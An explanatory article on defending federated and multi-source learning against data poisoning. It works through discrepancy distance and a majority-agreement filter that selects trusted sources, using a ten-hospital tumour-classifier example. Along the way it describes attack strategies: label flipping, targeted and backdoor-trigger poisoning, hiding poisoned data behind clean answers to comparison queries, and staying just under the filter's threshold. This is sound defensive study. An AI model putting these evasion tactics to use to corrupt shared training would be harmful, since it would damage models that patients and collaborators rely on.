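# Trusted data subsets as a defence against poisoning in federated and multi-source learning

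## Learning from many sources when some are hostile

A trusted data subset is the part of a training collection that a learning procedure accepts as safe to use when the data come from several suppliers, some of which may be hostile. It is a defence against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. It matters most where no single organisation can gather enough examples alone. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, name crowdsourcing platforms, websites, social network profiles and partner organisations as typical suppliers. Their data vary in quality even when nobody means harm. For example, two laboratories may measure the same genes with different devices, and an incompetent crowd worker may mislabel half a batch.

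A source is a party or origin that supplies its own dataset, such as a hospital, a device or a website. A source is honest if the adversary has not changed its data, and corrupted if the adversary may have changed its data in any way.

Most of what follows uses one example, in which ten hospitals want to train a shared classifier that tells whether a scan shows a tumour. Each hospital holds 1,000 labelled scans. An attacker has broken into the systems of two hospitals, and nobody else knows which two. Collaborations of this size exist. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* describes how Sheller and colleagues trained a model on MRI data from ten hospitals.

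### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, the learner receives examples that pair an input x, such as a scan, with the correct output y, such as tumour or no tumour. It then chooses a model that predicts y from x out of a set of models called the hypothesis class H. For a neural network of a given design, H contains one model for every setting of the weights. A loss function compares each prediction with the correct output. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution D, and that future cases also come from D.

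The goal is a model h with low risk R(h), the average loss on new draws from D. With the simple loss above, this is the error rate on future patients. The learner cannot compute R(h) because D is unknown, but it can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss on the m examples at hand. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the model ĥ with the smallest empirical risk. Its success is usually measured by the excess risk, R(ĥ) minus the risk of the best model in H. If the best model in H has a 4% error rate, the excess risk is only the part of ĥ's error rate above 4%.

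Low empirical risk is useful only if it implies low true risk. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, bases this link on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the empirical risks of all models in the class are simultaneously close to their true risks. The guarantee must cover all the models at once because the learner picks ĥ after seeing the data. A guarantee for one model fixed in advance would not cover a model chosen for its low empirical risk on this sample.

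For a finite class and losses between 0 and 1, the argument takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages of independent quantities, bounds the probability that one fixed model's empirical risk misses its true risk by more than ε. The bound is 2exp(−2mε²). Adding up this probability over all |H| models gives at most 2|H|exp(−2mε²) for the event that any of them misses. Set that equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the result is the uniform convergence rate:

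s(m, δ) = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) )

So with probability at least 1 − δ, risk and empirical risk differ by at most s for every model in H. Kakade notes in *Concentration and ERM* that the excess risk of ĥ is therefore at most 2s. This is because the risk of ĥ exceeds its empirical risk by at most s, its empirical risk is no higher than the best model's, and the best model's empirical risk exceeds its risk by at most s.

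Pooling data lowers the bound on excess risk. With a class of 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, one hospital with 1,000 scans gets s ≈ 0.073, so its excess risk could be as high as 15 percentage points. All ten hospitals together, with 10,000 honest scans, get s ≈ 0.023 and an excess risk below 5 points. The size of the class matters much less than the size of the sample because it enters through a logarithm. Using a million models instead of a thousand would raise the single hospital's s only from 0.073 to 0.094.

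Real models have continuous parameters, so in theory their classes are infinite. As a rough workaround, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest applying the formula to the number of models a computer can represent, which is at most 2^(64d) if it stores each of d parameters in 64 bits. But the resulting estimate can be too large to be useful. For a network with a million parameters and 1,000 scans, it gives s ≈ 149, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sharper measures of class size exist, but a guarantee stated in terms of s is still only as tight as the bound one can prove on s.

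### From one dataset to ten

In multi-source learning, the learner receives N datasets of m samples each and a record of each sample's source. If k sources are honest, the fraction of sources that are corrupted is α = (N − k)/N. In the hospital example, N = 10, m = 1,000, k = 8 and α = 0.2. The learner must return a single model with low excess risk, and it may inspect and compare the datasets in any way.

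Knowing which source each sample came from helps the learner a good deal. If the learner pools all the data, nothing links the attacker's 2,000 scans to each other among the 8,000 good ones. In a single dataset, an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the samples can keep any learner from reaching the best model, however much data there is. Lampert (2023) argues in *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources* that having several sources makes the adversary's job harder, rather than making learning itself easier, because the manipulation has to respect the boundaries between sources.

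Hospitals often cannot share their scans, and federated learning is the usual response. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences, describe a setup in which participants, including hospitals, keep their raw data and send only changes to the model to a central server. In each round of training, the server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it further on local data and returns an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server then combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

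In the hospital example, the server never receives a scan. It receives ten lists of d numbers per round, and has to start from those when judging who is honest. A compromised hospital can still train on poisoned scans and report the result faithfully, but it can also skip the training and send any numbers. If the server averages the updates, a single hostile participant can move the average anywhere.

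Defences against poisoning are still uncommon in practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compiled the features of 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities and found a named defence against poisoning in three: IBM's, Alibaba's and the academic platform Flower. In medicine, federated learning itself is still mostly at the research stage. In the systematic review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, only 13% of studies reported real clinical deployment.

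### Data poisoning and its two kinds of harm

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (US standards agency, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks on the model's parameters, such as the hospital's invented updates.

An attacker may want the model to fail in general. In the hospital example, the two compromised hospitals could flip all their labels, marking tumours as healthy tissue and healthy tissue as tumours. If this works, the classifier gets worse for everyone, and a routine accuracy check on clean scans will probably reveal it. NIST calls such attacks availability poisoning and says they usually show up in standard performance metrics, though detecting them only after training is undesirable.

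Targeted poisoning aims to change a classifier's predictions on chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. The attacker might want the classifier to miss tumours in scans from one particular machine. If those scans make up one in a thousand, getting every one of them wrong lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 2.3-point gap between risk and empirical risk that chance alone could produce in the pooled data. In a backdoor attack, a related method, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained classifier then gives the same false label to any image with the patch. Ordinary patients' scans carry no patch, so the risk on D need not change. A guarantee about excess risk covers only average error, so it can hold even when either attack fully succeeds. NIST calls targeted poisoning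 notoriously hard to defend against.

The practical danger of poisoning is less settled than the number of published attacks suggests. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which mislabelled data did little damage in a federated system, possibly because honest updates diluted its effect. When Chen and colleagues tested attacks under practical constraints, several that had looked consistently strong became much weaker or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Random selection is part of the explanation. If a server picks 10 of 100 participants for each round, an attacker needs to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of those picked are his. This is somewhat reassuring for the operator of a network of phones, but not for the ten hospitals, which all take part in every round.

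### Two adversaries

Proving anything about a defence requires specifying what the attacker can do. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) starts with N clean datasets, all drawn from the same distribution D, and defines an adversary as any function that takes in these datasets and returns N datasets of the same size, some of them altered. The adversary may know all the data, D and the learning algorithm. The learner gets only the returned datasets, with no indication of what has changed. This model is deliberately pessimistic, so a defence that works against such an adversary also works against errors from a broken scanner or a careless annotator, provided they affect no more than the permitted number of sources.

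The paper defines two such adversaries, which differ in when they choose their victims.

The fixed-set adversary can alter only the datasets outside G, a set of k honest sources fixed before any data is drawn. The hospital example so far fits this model. Hackers have broken into two particular hospitals and can coordinate what the two submit, but they can't switch to a more convenient pair.

The flexible-set adversary inspects all ten hospitals' datasets before choosing which N − k to corrupt. It can still corrupt only two, but it can choose any of the 45 possible pairs.

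Either adversary can replace its two datasets with anything, but the flexible-set adversary also chooses which honest data the learner loses. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 scans show a rare tumour, and by chance two hospitals hold 25 of them. The flexible-set adversary can pick those two, leaving 15 cases among the other eight hospitals, when eight hospitals would hold 32 on average. The remaining 8,000 scans are all genuine, but together they are no longer a fair sample from D. A proof against this adversary therefore has to cover all 45 possible sets of eight remaining hospitals at once, while a proof against the fixed-set adversary has to cover only one.

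Both definitions rely on the assumption that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. Real hospitals rarely meet this assumption exactly, because their patients and scanners differ.

### Two meanings of "trusted"

The word "trusted" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. Konstantinov and colleagues use both in the same paper. They describe the 2019 method of Konstantinov and Lampert as relying on a trusted subset known to the learner, and a few pages later they use "trusted" for the sources that their own algorithm has selected.

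The learner can start with a small reference dataset that it assumes to be clean, and judge every source by comparison with it. In the hospital example, two radiologists might re-read 100 scans whose origin is beyond doubt. Konstantinov and Lampert use this approach, as do Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) in *FLTrust*, a defence for federated learning in which the server operator collects the clean examples, called the root dataset, by hand.

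Trust can also be inferred, without anyone vouching for any data beforehand. The learner compares the sources with one another and accepts those that agree with enough of the rest. Two sources agree if their discrepancy is small, where discrepancy is the largest difference between the two datasets' empirical risks over all models in the class. A source that passes is "trusted" only in the sense that it should be safe to train on. It may be honest, or it may be corrupted too slightly to do much harm to the average. If the two compromised hospitals make only small changes, the trusted subset can correctly contain all ten hospitals.

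The two kinds of trust fail in different circumstances. Inferred trust needs an honest majority. If six of the ten hospitals collude and submit false data that agree with each other, a rule based on agreement will accept the six and may well reject the four honest ones. Cao and colleagues make this objection to defences that only compare participants. They argue that, from the server's perspective, every participant could be malicious, so the server has no root of trust for deciding which updates are suspicious.

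With a trusted reference dataset, Konstantinov and Lampert need no assumption about how many sources are corrupted. But somebody has to vouch for the reference data, and an attacker who corrupts those 100 scans has corrupted the standard for judging every other source. Even a clean reference dataset gives only a rough comparison when it is small. With 100 scans and the same class of 1,000 models, s is about 0.23, so a hospital could look quite different from the reference dataset by chance alone.

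Calling a dataset trusted is therefore not very informative unless we know what each kind of trust guarantees about the final model, and under which assumptions.

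## Measuring how far apart two sources are

Whether the learner starts from a reference dataset or looks for agreement among the sources, it needs a number for how much two datasets differ. The discrepancy, the largest gap between their empirical risks over all models in the class, is such a number. In symbols:

d(S₁, S₂) = sup over h in H of | R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h) |

Here R̂₁(h) and R̂₂(h) are the empirical risks of h on the datasets S₁ and S₂. The supremum (sup) is the largest gap between the two risks over all h in H, or the value the gaps approach if there is no largest one. When losses lie between 0 and 1, so does the discrepancy. If two hospitals have a discrepancy of 0.3, some classifier in H has error rates on their scans that differ by 30 percentage points, and no classifier in H has a larger difference.

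### A worked example

Suppose that each dataset contains the points 1 to 10 and that H contains only threshold classifiers, which label a point positive if it is at least t. On these points only eleven thresholds behave differently, t = 1 to t = 11. Source A labels points positive from 6 upwards, and source B from 4 upwards. Source C is A with all labels flipped. The error rates of five of the thresholds are:

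| Source | t = 1 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 | t = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

A and B disagree on only two of the ten points, 4 and 5, so a model's error rates on the two sources can differ by at most 0.2, and d(A, B) = 0.2. Threshold 6 has an error rate of 0 on A and 1 on C, so d(A, C) = 1. The largest gap between B and C is 0.8, reached at thresholds 4, 5 and 6, so d(B, C) = 0.8.

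The distance between two sources depends on which classifiers H contains. Suppose every point has a second feature, brightness, which is 0 throughout A. Source D has the same points and labels as A, but its brightness is 1 throughout. Threshold classifiers do not use brightness, so each makes the same errors on D as on A, and d(A, D) = 0 even though the two datasets have no example in common. If H also contained the rule "positive if the point is at least 6 and its brightness is 0", that rule would make no errors on A and get half of D wrong, and the distance would rise to 0.5.

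### Why a close dataset is safe to train on

Suppose S₂ comes from an honest hospital, S₁ comes from a hospital that may be corrupted, and their discrepancy is ε. Every model's empirical risk on S₁ is then within ε of its empirical risk on S₂. Uniform convergence puts the empirical risk on S₂ within s of the true risk, so the empirical risk on S₁ is within s + ε of the true risk, for all models at once. The argument that gave an excess risk of at most 2s for clean data now applies with s + ε in place of s. A model ĥ trained on S₁ alone satisfies:

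R(ĥ) − min over h in H of R(h) ≤ 2s + 2ε

For a single hospital in the running example, a discrepancy of 0.05 raises the bound on excess risk from about 15 to about 25 percentage points. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) proves a bound with the same factor of two for data whose distribution changes over time.

The argument holds however S₁ was produced, whether the attacker altered a few labels or invented all 1,000 scans. Konstantinov and colleagues point out that the discrepancy is well defined even for data not drawn from any distribution, which a defence against arbitrary corruption requires.

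The bound can be pessimistic. If A represents the truth and the learner trains on B, the learner picks the threshold 4, which has an error rate of 0.2 on A, while the bound allows 0.4. The supremum also covers models that no sensible learner would choose, so a large discrepancy does not prove that a dataset would do harm.

Even two honest sources differ by chance. Each one's empirical risks can differ from the true risks by up to s, so the distance between the two sources can be up to 2s. In the running example, two honest hospitals can be up to 0.15 apart.

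### Where the discrepancy comes from

*Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) presents an algorithm for detecting when a stream of measurements, such as the strength of metal beams from a factory, starts to follow a different distribution. The algorithm compares a window of older points with a sliding window of the newest ones and reports a change when the distance between the windows exceeds a limit. This requires a distance that can be estimated from two finite samples.

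Total variation, the obvious candidate, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Kifer and colleagues considered it much too sensitive. They mention two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. This difference has no practical interest, yet the total variation distance is 0.2. Total variation can also be impractical to estimate. They cite a result that, with n possible outcomes, some pairs of distributions are far apart in total variation but almost impossible to tell apart with fewer than about n^(2/3) samples. A 10 by 10 pixel grey image with 256 shades has about 10^241 possible values, so telling such a pair apart would take more than 10^160 images.

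Their solution was to compare probabilities only on a family of sets chosen in advance. If the family consists of all sets of the form "everything below x", the result is (apart from a factor of 2 in their definition) the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the difference between two samples. The number of samples needed then depends on how complex the family is rather than on the number of possible outcomes.

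The discrepancy for 0/1 loss fits this scheme, again apart from the factor of 2. Each model h has a set of labelled examples that it misclassifies, and the share of a dataset in that set is h's empirical risk. The discrepancy is therefore the largest difference between the two sources' shares over all such sets. For threshold classifiers on the real line and 1,000 points per source, the measured discrepancy is within 0.22 of the discrepancy between the underlying distributions with 95% probability, by the theorem of Kifer and colleagues.

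Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, applied the idea to domain adaptation, where a learner trains on data from one setting for use in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that is trained on existing users' email and then has to work for a new user. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the distance from classification errors to general losses and named it the discrepancy distance. They note that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so d(A, C) never exceeds d(A, B) + d(B, C). In the worked example the two sides are equal. They also note that two different distributions can have a distance of zero, as A and D do.

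These domain adaptation papers compare only inputs, because a new user has usually not labelled any email. They measure how often two models in H disagree with each other on each dataset, which does not depend on the labels. That would be a serious gap in a defence against poisoning, because A and C contain the same points and so have a distance of zero, even though every label in C is wrong. Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead compare each model's predictions with the labels, and Konstantinov and Lampert adopted this version for their work on untrusted sources.

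### Why other distances serve less well

To compare two sources, the learner needs a measure it can estimate from samples of realistic size, and a small value must imply that training on either dataset gives a similar result.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. It is infinite if an outcome is possible under the first distribution but impossible under the second. A and D share no examples, so the KL divergence computed directly from them is infinite and the total variation is at its maximum. Yet a learner that uses thresholds could swap one dataset for the other without any effect. Konstantinov and Lampert object that such measures are hard to estimate from finite data, and that they are too strict because they do not depend on the learning problem.

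The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. It takes account of how similar two inputs are, but the number of samples needed to estimate it generally grows exponentially with the number of features. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021), a method for filtering out harmful sources, rules out KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance because they cannot be estimated efficiently from finite samples.

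Classical two-sample tests are easy to compute, but according to Iofinova and colleagues they do not guarantee that similar-looking datasets produce similar classifiers. Student's t-test, for example, compares averages. The average point is 5.5 in both A and C, and half the labels are positive in both, so a t-test on the points or on the labels would show no difference. A newer test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the averages of a large family of functions at once. These functions are usually smooth, but a classifier's 0/1 loss jumps at its decision boundary, so a small MMD does not guarantee a small difference in error rates.

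### Computing it by training a classifier

With eleven thresholds, a learner can check every model. For large model classes, Ben-David and colleagues found that they could compute their unlabelled distance by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Konstantinov and Lampert derive a similar method for the labelled version, for binary classification with 0/1 loss.

Flip all the labels in S₂ and call the result S₂′. Every prediction that was wrong on S₂ is right on S₂′, and the other way round, so R̂₂(h) = 1 − R̂₂′(h). Therefore:

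R̂₂(h) − R̂₁(h) = 1 − ( R̂₁(h) + R̂₂′(h) )

If the datasets are the same size, the sum in brackets is twice the error rate of h on the pooled set S₁ ∪ S₂′. Call this pooled error P(h). The gap is 1 − 2P(h), which is largest when P(h) is smallest. So the learner pools the two sets, trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible, and reads off:

d(S₁, S₂) = 1 − 2 × min over h in H of P(h)

If the two datasets agree, pooling one with a label-flipped copy of the other produces a set full of contradictions. No model can do much better than 50% accuracy on it, so the distance is close to 0. When the datasets differ in size, the learner weights the examples so that both datasets count equally in the pooled error.

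The formula covers only models that do worse on S₂ than on S₁, while the discrepancy takes the absolute value of the gap. This makes no difference if H is closed under negation, as linear classifiers are, meaning that for every model it also contains the one with all predictions reversed. Reversing the predictions changes the sign of the gap but not its size, so the largest gap is the same in both directions. For other classes, the learner must train a second time, with the labels of S₁ flipped instead of those of S₂, and take the larger result.

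The formula can give the wrong distance when H does not contain the reversals of its classifiers. This is the case for threshold classifiers, which always label the upper points positive. Source C is A with every label reversed, so if the learner compares them by flipping C's labels, the pooled set is two copies of A. The threshold 6 makes no errors on this set, and the formula correctly gives a distance of 1. If the learner flips A's labels instead, the pooled set is two copies of C. The best threshold gets half of this set wrong, so the formula gives 0, and a learner that used only this flip would mistake C for a perfect match.

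Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, so a full comparison takes 45 training runs on 2,000 scans each, or 90 if the class is not closed under negation.

### Linear classifiers

Finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest training errors is NP-hard when there are many features. No known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A learner can quickly check whether some linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, but the problem becomes hard when the classes overlap and the learner has to choose which points to misclassify.

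No method of computing the discrepancy can avoid this difficulty. For a class closed under negation, the discrepancy between any dataset S and a copy with flipped labels is 1 minus twice the smallest error rate on S. A fast method for computing discrepancies would therefore also find the smallest error rate quickly. Iofinova and colleagues add that even approximating the answer is difficult under realistic conditions.

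In practice, they replace the error count with a convex surrogate, a loss that is easy to minimise because it has no misleading local minima. They train a classifier on the pooled set with cross-entropy loss, then count the errors it makes on each dataset. Konstantinov and Lampert use square loss for the same purpose.

The classifier found in this way is a member of H, so its gap can't exceed the true discrepancy. If a learner accepts any source whose measured distance is below some limit, an honest source that would pass the exact test also passes the approximate one. But a corrupted source can now pass even though its true discrepancy is above the limit, because the surrogate didn't find a classifier with a large enough gap. The bound of 2s + 2ε holds for the true discrepancy, so it no longer follows from the measured value. The final model comes from equally imperfect training, so gaps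 that are too hard for the test to find may also be too hard to find to do damage, but no theorem here guarantees this.

### Deep networks

For deep networks, training on the pooled set again gives at best a lower bound on the supremum, and there is usually no way to tell how large the gap is.

A more basic problem is that the discrepancy becomes useless when the class is too flexible. Suppose a network can fit any labelling of the 2,000 scans pooled from two hospitals, as networks with far more parameters than training examples often can. Then some setting of its weights is right on every scan from the first hospital and wrong on every scan from the second, so the discrepancy is 1. The same is true for every pair of hospitals, including two honest ones. The uniform convergence rate is useless for such networks for the same reason.

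The available experiments avoid the problem by measuring the distance in a smaller class. For a set of animal photographs, Konstantinov and Lampert used a network already trained on other images to turn each photograph into a list of features, reduced these to 100 numbers, and trained linear classifiers on them. Their result does not cover a learner that then retrains the whole network on the accepted data. Iofinova and colleagues also tried boosted decision trees, which are non-linear. They warn that non-linear classes take more computation to compare and need larger sources for a reliable estimate. As a compromise, they compared the sources using linear classifiers and trained the trees on the data that passed. This worked well in their tests, but they acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

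Another option is to take the supremum over only part of the class, such as models that already perform reasonably well. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) describes earlier work on such a "local discrepancy", which is less conservative than the full version, and notes that one cannot estimate it in standard domain adaptation. Estimating it is more feasible when sources supply labels. However, the restricted distance protects only the models that remain in the comparison.

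### When a source will not reveal its data

Everything so far assumes the learner can see both datasets. But hospitals, for example, may refuse to share their scans. Konstantinov and Lampert describe two ways to compare a private source with the learner's reference dataset.

If the learner can share the reference dataset, each source can do the calculation itself. In the hospital example, the learner would send all ten hospitals the 100 scans that the radiologists re-read. Each hospital would flip the labels of one set, pool it with the other, train a model on the result, and send back a single number.

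If the reference dataset must stay private too, the learner can search for the worst model by exchanging models and gradients. This works because the gap between the two risks is a difference of two terms, each of which depends on only one dataset. The learner sends a candidate model to a hospital, which returns the gradient of its loss on a batch of scans, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. The learner subtracts the corresponding gradient for the reference scans and moves the model in the direction that widens the gap. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the discrepancy. The 0/1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient and the search again needs a smooth surrogate. A server could compare two hospitals in the same way by sending each candidate model to both.

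Gradients can reveal information about the scans used to compute them. For the later training stage, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the participants' gradients. This would not protect the gradients used in the comparison, because the server needs each hospital's gradient separately to assess that hospital.

Both methods also depend on honest answers from the parties under suspicion. A hospital that computes its own distance can skip the calculation and report 0. If the server compares hospitals in pairs and relies on their reports, a hostile hospital can also claim a large distance to an honest one to make the honest one look suspicious. Gradient queries make lying slightly harder, but an attacker can easily keep the hospital's original, clean scans, answer all queries from those, and use the poisoned scans when training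 begins. The answers are consistent with each other and with an honest hospital's because they come from genuine data.

Konstantinov and Lampert propose running the local calculation in trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, which can prove to an outsider that a particular program ran without interference. This stops a hospital from inventing the result, but an attacker could still give clean scans to the program and poisoned ones to the training procedure. A source that hands over its data can't do this, because the same dataset is used for both. To prevent it when the data stays private, the hardware would have to fix the dataset before the comparison and run the training on that same dataset.

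## Finding the trusted subset by majority agreement

Comparing ten hospitals in pairs gives 45 distances, but the learner still has to decide which hospitals to train on. A large distance between two hospitals suggests that at least one of them is corrupted, but it doesn't show which. A small distance doesn't prove that either is honest, because an attacker can give two corrupted hospitals the same data. Konstantinov and colleagues solve this by counting how many other sources are close to each source. If most sources are honest and draw from the same distribution, every honest source has many others close to it. A corrupted source can have as many only if its data stays close to honest data.

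### The algorithm

The learner starts with N datasets of m samples each, a hypothesis class H with a known uniform convergence rate s, and a tolerated failure probability δ. It then takes four steps:

1. For every pair of sources i and j, compute the discrepancy d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ).
2. For each source i, count the other sources j with d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) ≤ sᵢ + sⱼ, where sᵢ is the uniform convergence rate for dataset Sᵢ at failure probability δ/(2N).
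3. Accept source i into the trusted subset T if its count is at least ⌊N/2⌋, which is N/2 rounded down.
4. Pool the data of all sources in T and choose the model with the lowest empirical risk on the pool.

Chance alone is unlikely to put two honest sources further apart than the threshold sᵢ + sⱼ. For a finite class, s depends only on the number of samples, so it is the same for every hospital. With 1,000 models, 1,000 scans per hospital and δ = 0.05, s is about 0.082 and the threshold is about 0.165. This is slightly more than the 0.15 calculated earlier for two honest hospitals, because the limit now has to hold for all the honest hospitals at once and the learner must divide δ among them.

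With ten hospitals, a hospital needs at least five of the other nine within 0.165. Five works for any number of corrupted hospitals up to four. With four corrupted, each of the six honest hospitals has exactly five honest others, so requiring six could shut out every honest hospital. Requiring three would be too weak, because each of the four corrupted hospitals could meet it by agreeing with the other three.

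Suppose one type of tumour appears in a tenth of all scans. The attacker takes 1,000 scans of this type, labels them all healthy, and submits the same 1,000 scans from both compromised hospitals. A learner that pools all the data has about 800 correctly labelled scans of this type and 2,000 wrongly labelled. The model with the lowest empirical risk misses this type of tumour, which adds about ten percentage points to its error rate on real patients.

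The filter stops this attack. A model that recognises the tumour might have an error rate of 4% at the honest hospitals, but it is wrong on all of the attacker's scans. The discrepancy between a compromised hospital and an honest one is therefore about 0.96, far above the threshold. The two compromised hospitals are at distance 0 from each other, but each has only one neighbour. Each honest hospital has the other seven honest hospitals as neighbours, so the learner trains on the 8,000 honest scans.

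A more careful attacker might replace only 40 of the 1,000 scans at each compromised hospital. By Hoeffding's inequality, all ten original datasets are within about 0.12 of each other with 95% probability. Replacing 40 scans changes any model's error rate by at most 0.04, so each altered dataset is still within 0.16 of every honest one, and the filter accepts it. But the pool of 10,000 scans contains only 80 false ones, which can change a model's empirical risk by at most 0.008. According to Lampert, the filter is intended to include manipulated datasets that look like the originals.

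The attacker cannot use the count to get an honest hospital rejected. Corrupted hospitals can raise an honest hospital's count by being close to it, but they can't reduce the number of honest hospitals nearby. This holds only if the learner computes the distances itself.

### Why the filter works

The proof by Konstantinov and colleagues first separates the role of chance from the role of the attacker. Write s(m) for the rate used in the threshold, s(m, δ/(2N)), and s(km) for the rate of the pooled honest data, s(km, δ/2). The fixed-set adversary cannot touch the k honest sources, so ordinary uniform convergence applies to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements are true for every model in H:

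- On each honest source, the empirical risk is within s(m) of the true risk.
- On the pooled data of all k honest sources, the empirical risk is within s(km) of the true risk.

Each honest source breaks its limit with probability at most δ/(2N). There are at most N honest sources, so the probability that any of them breaks its limit is at most δ/2. The pooled data add at most another δ/2, so the probability that any limit is broken is at most δ.

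The rest of the argument involves no probability. Once both statements hold, the conclusion follows whatever the attacker submits, even if he has seen all the data and knows the algorithm.

**The filter accepts every honest source.** The previous section showed that any two honest sources are then at most 2s(m) apart, which is the threshold. More than half of the sources are honest, so each honest source is within the threshold of at least ⌊N/2⌋ other honest sources and passes.

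**Any corrupted source that passes is close to an honest one.** It needs ⌊N/2⌋ neighbours to pass, and there are fewer other corrupted sources than that, so at least one neighbour must be honest. In the hospital example, a corrupted hospital needs five neighbours and only one of them can be corrupted, so at least four are honest. Every model's empirical risk on the corrupted source is within 2s(m) of its empirical risk on an honest neighbour, which is within s(m) of the true risk. The empirical risk on the corrupted source therefore differs from the true risk by at most 3s(m), or about 0.247 for the hospitals.

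**The pooled data give a good estimate of the risk.** It would be valid to apply the limit of 3s(m) to all accepted sources, but the resulting bound on excess risk would be 6s(m). That is worse than the bound for one honest hospital alone. The proof gets a better result by treating the honest data as a single large sample. Let R̂_G be the empirical risk on the pooled honest data and R̂_T the empirical risk on everything the filter accepts. All sources have the same size, so:

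R̂_T(h) = (k/|T|) · R̂_G(h) + (1/|T|) · (sum of R̂ᵢ(h) over the corrupted sources i in T)

The honest part is within s(km) of the true risk, and each corrupted source is within 3s(m). Weighting these errors by their shares of the pool gives:

|R̂_T(h) − R(h)| ≤ (k/|T|) · s(km) + ((|T| − k)/|T|) · 3s(m) ≤ s(km) + 3α · s(m)

The last inequality replaces k/|T| with 1 and uses the fact that corrupted sources make up at most a fraction α of T. They reach that fraction only if the filter accepts every source.

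This holds for all models at once, so by the usual argument for empirical risk minimisation, the learned model's excess risk is at most twice the largest gap between R̂_T and R.

The filter therefore removes an attacker's data if he changes them a lot, and limits their influence if he changes them little enough to pass. In the hospital example, two corrupted hospitals can shift a model's pooled empirical risk by at most 0.2 × 0.247, or about 0.049. An attacker who knows the threshold does best to stay just within it.

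### The theorem

These steps prove the main theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues. For any fixed-set adversary with α < 1/2, the learned model ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(ĥ) − min over h in H of R(h) ≤ 2s(km, δ/2) + 6α · s(m, δ/(2N))

If s differs between sources, the bound uses the largest value. 2s(km) is the ordinary statistical error of learning from km honest samples. 6α · s(m) is the additional error from the corrupted sources, which is proportional to the attacker's share.

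Both terms go to zero as m grows, even if N and α stay the same. So for any hypothesis class H with uniform convergence, a learner with enough samples per source can get arbitrarily close to the best model in H, even when a fixed minority of the sources is corrupted. As noted earlier, an adversary who corrupts a fixed fraction of a single dataset can prevent this, however large the dataset is.

Adding more sources helps much less than adding samples to each source. With two of the ten hospitals corrupted, the bound is 0.152. With 100 hospitals of the same size, 20 of them corrupted, it falls only to 0.124. The 6α · s(m) term limits the improvement, and it rises slightly because the learner has to divide δ among more sources. Ten hospitals with 10,000 scans each have the same total number of scans, but a bound of 0.048. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, when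 α is fixed, every method needs larger sources to approach the best model.

None of the algorithm's four steps uses k or α, which is convenient because partners in a joint project rarely know how many of them have been hacked. When no hospital is corrupted, the algorithm accepts all ten with high probability, and the bound is 0.048. This is only slightly weaker than the bound of 0.046 from pooling ten hospitals that are known to be honest.

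The algorithm also works unchanged against the flexible-set adversary, who looks at all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt. But the proof must now cover all 45 possible sets of eight remaining hospitals, so it divides the failure probability for the pooled data by 45, and s(km, δ/2) becomes s(km, δ/90). The bound rises only from 0.152 to 0.160 because δ enters the formula through a logarithm.

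### How fast the bound shrinks

For most standard classes, s shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound against a fixed-set adversary is then of order:

1/√(km) + α/√m

An honest source that trains alone learns at a rate of 1/√m. If α is zero, the rate becomes 1/√(Nm), the usual rate for learning from all Nm samples. Konstantinov and colleagues note that some gradient-based methods for distributed training reach nearly the same rate, with an extra term of order 1/m. These methods are practical, but their guarantees require stricter assumptions, such as a convex loss.

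Against the flexible-set adversary, the proven rate is weaker:

1/√(km) + α^(1/4)/√m

The number of possible honest sets grows exponentially with N, so its logarithm grows in proportion to N. This cancels the benefit of a larger N and leaves a term that only larger sources can reduce. The difference matters most when α is small. At α = 0.01, the fourth root of α is about 0.32, more than thirty times α.

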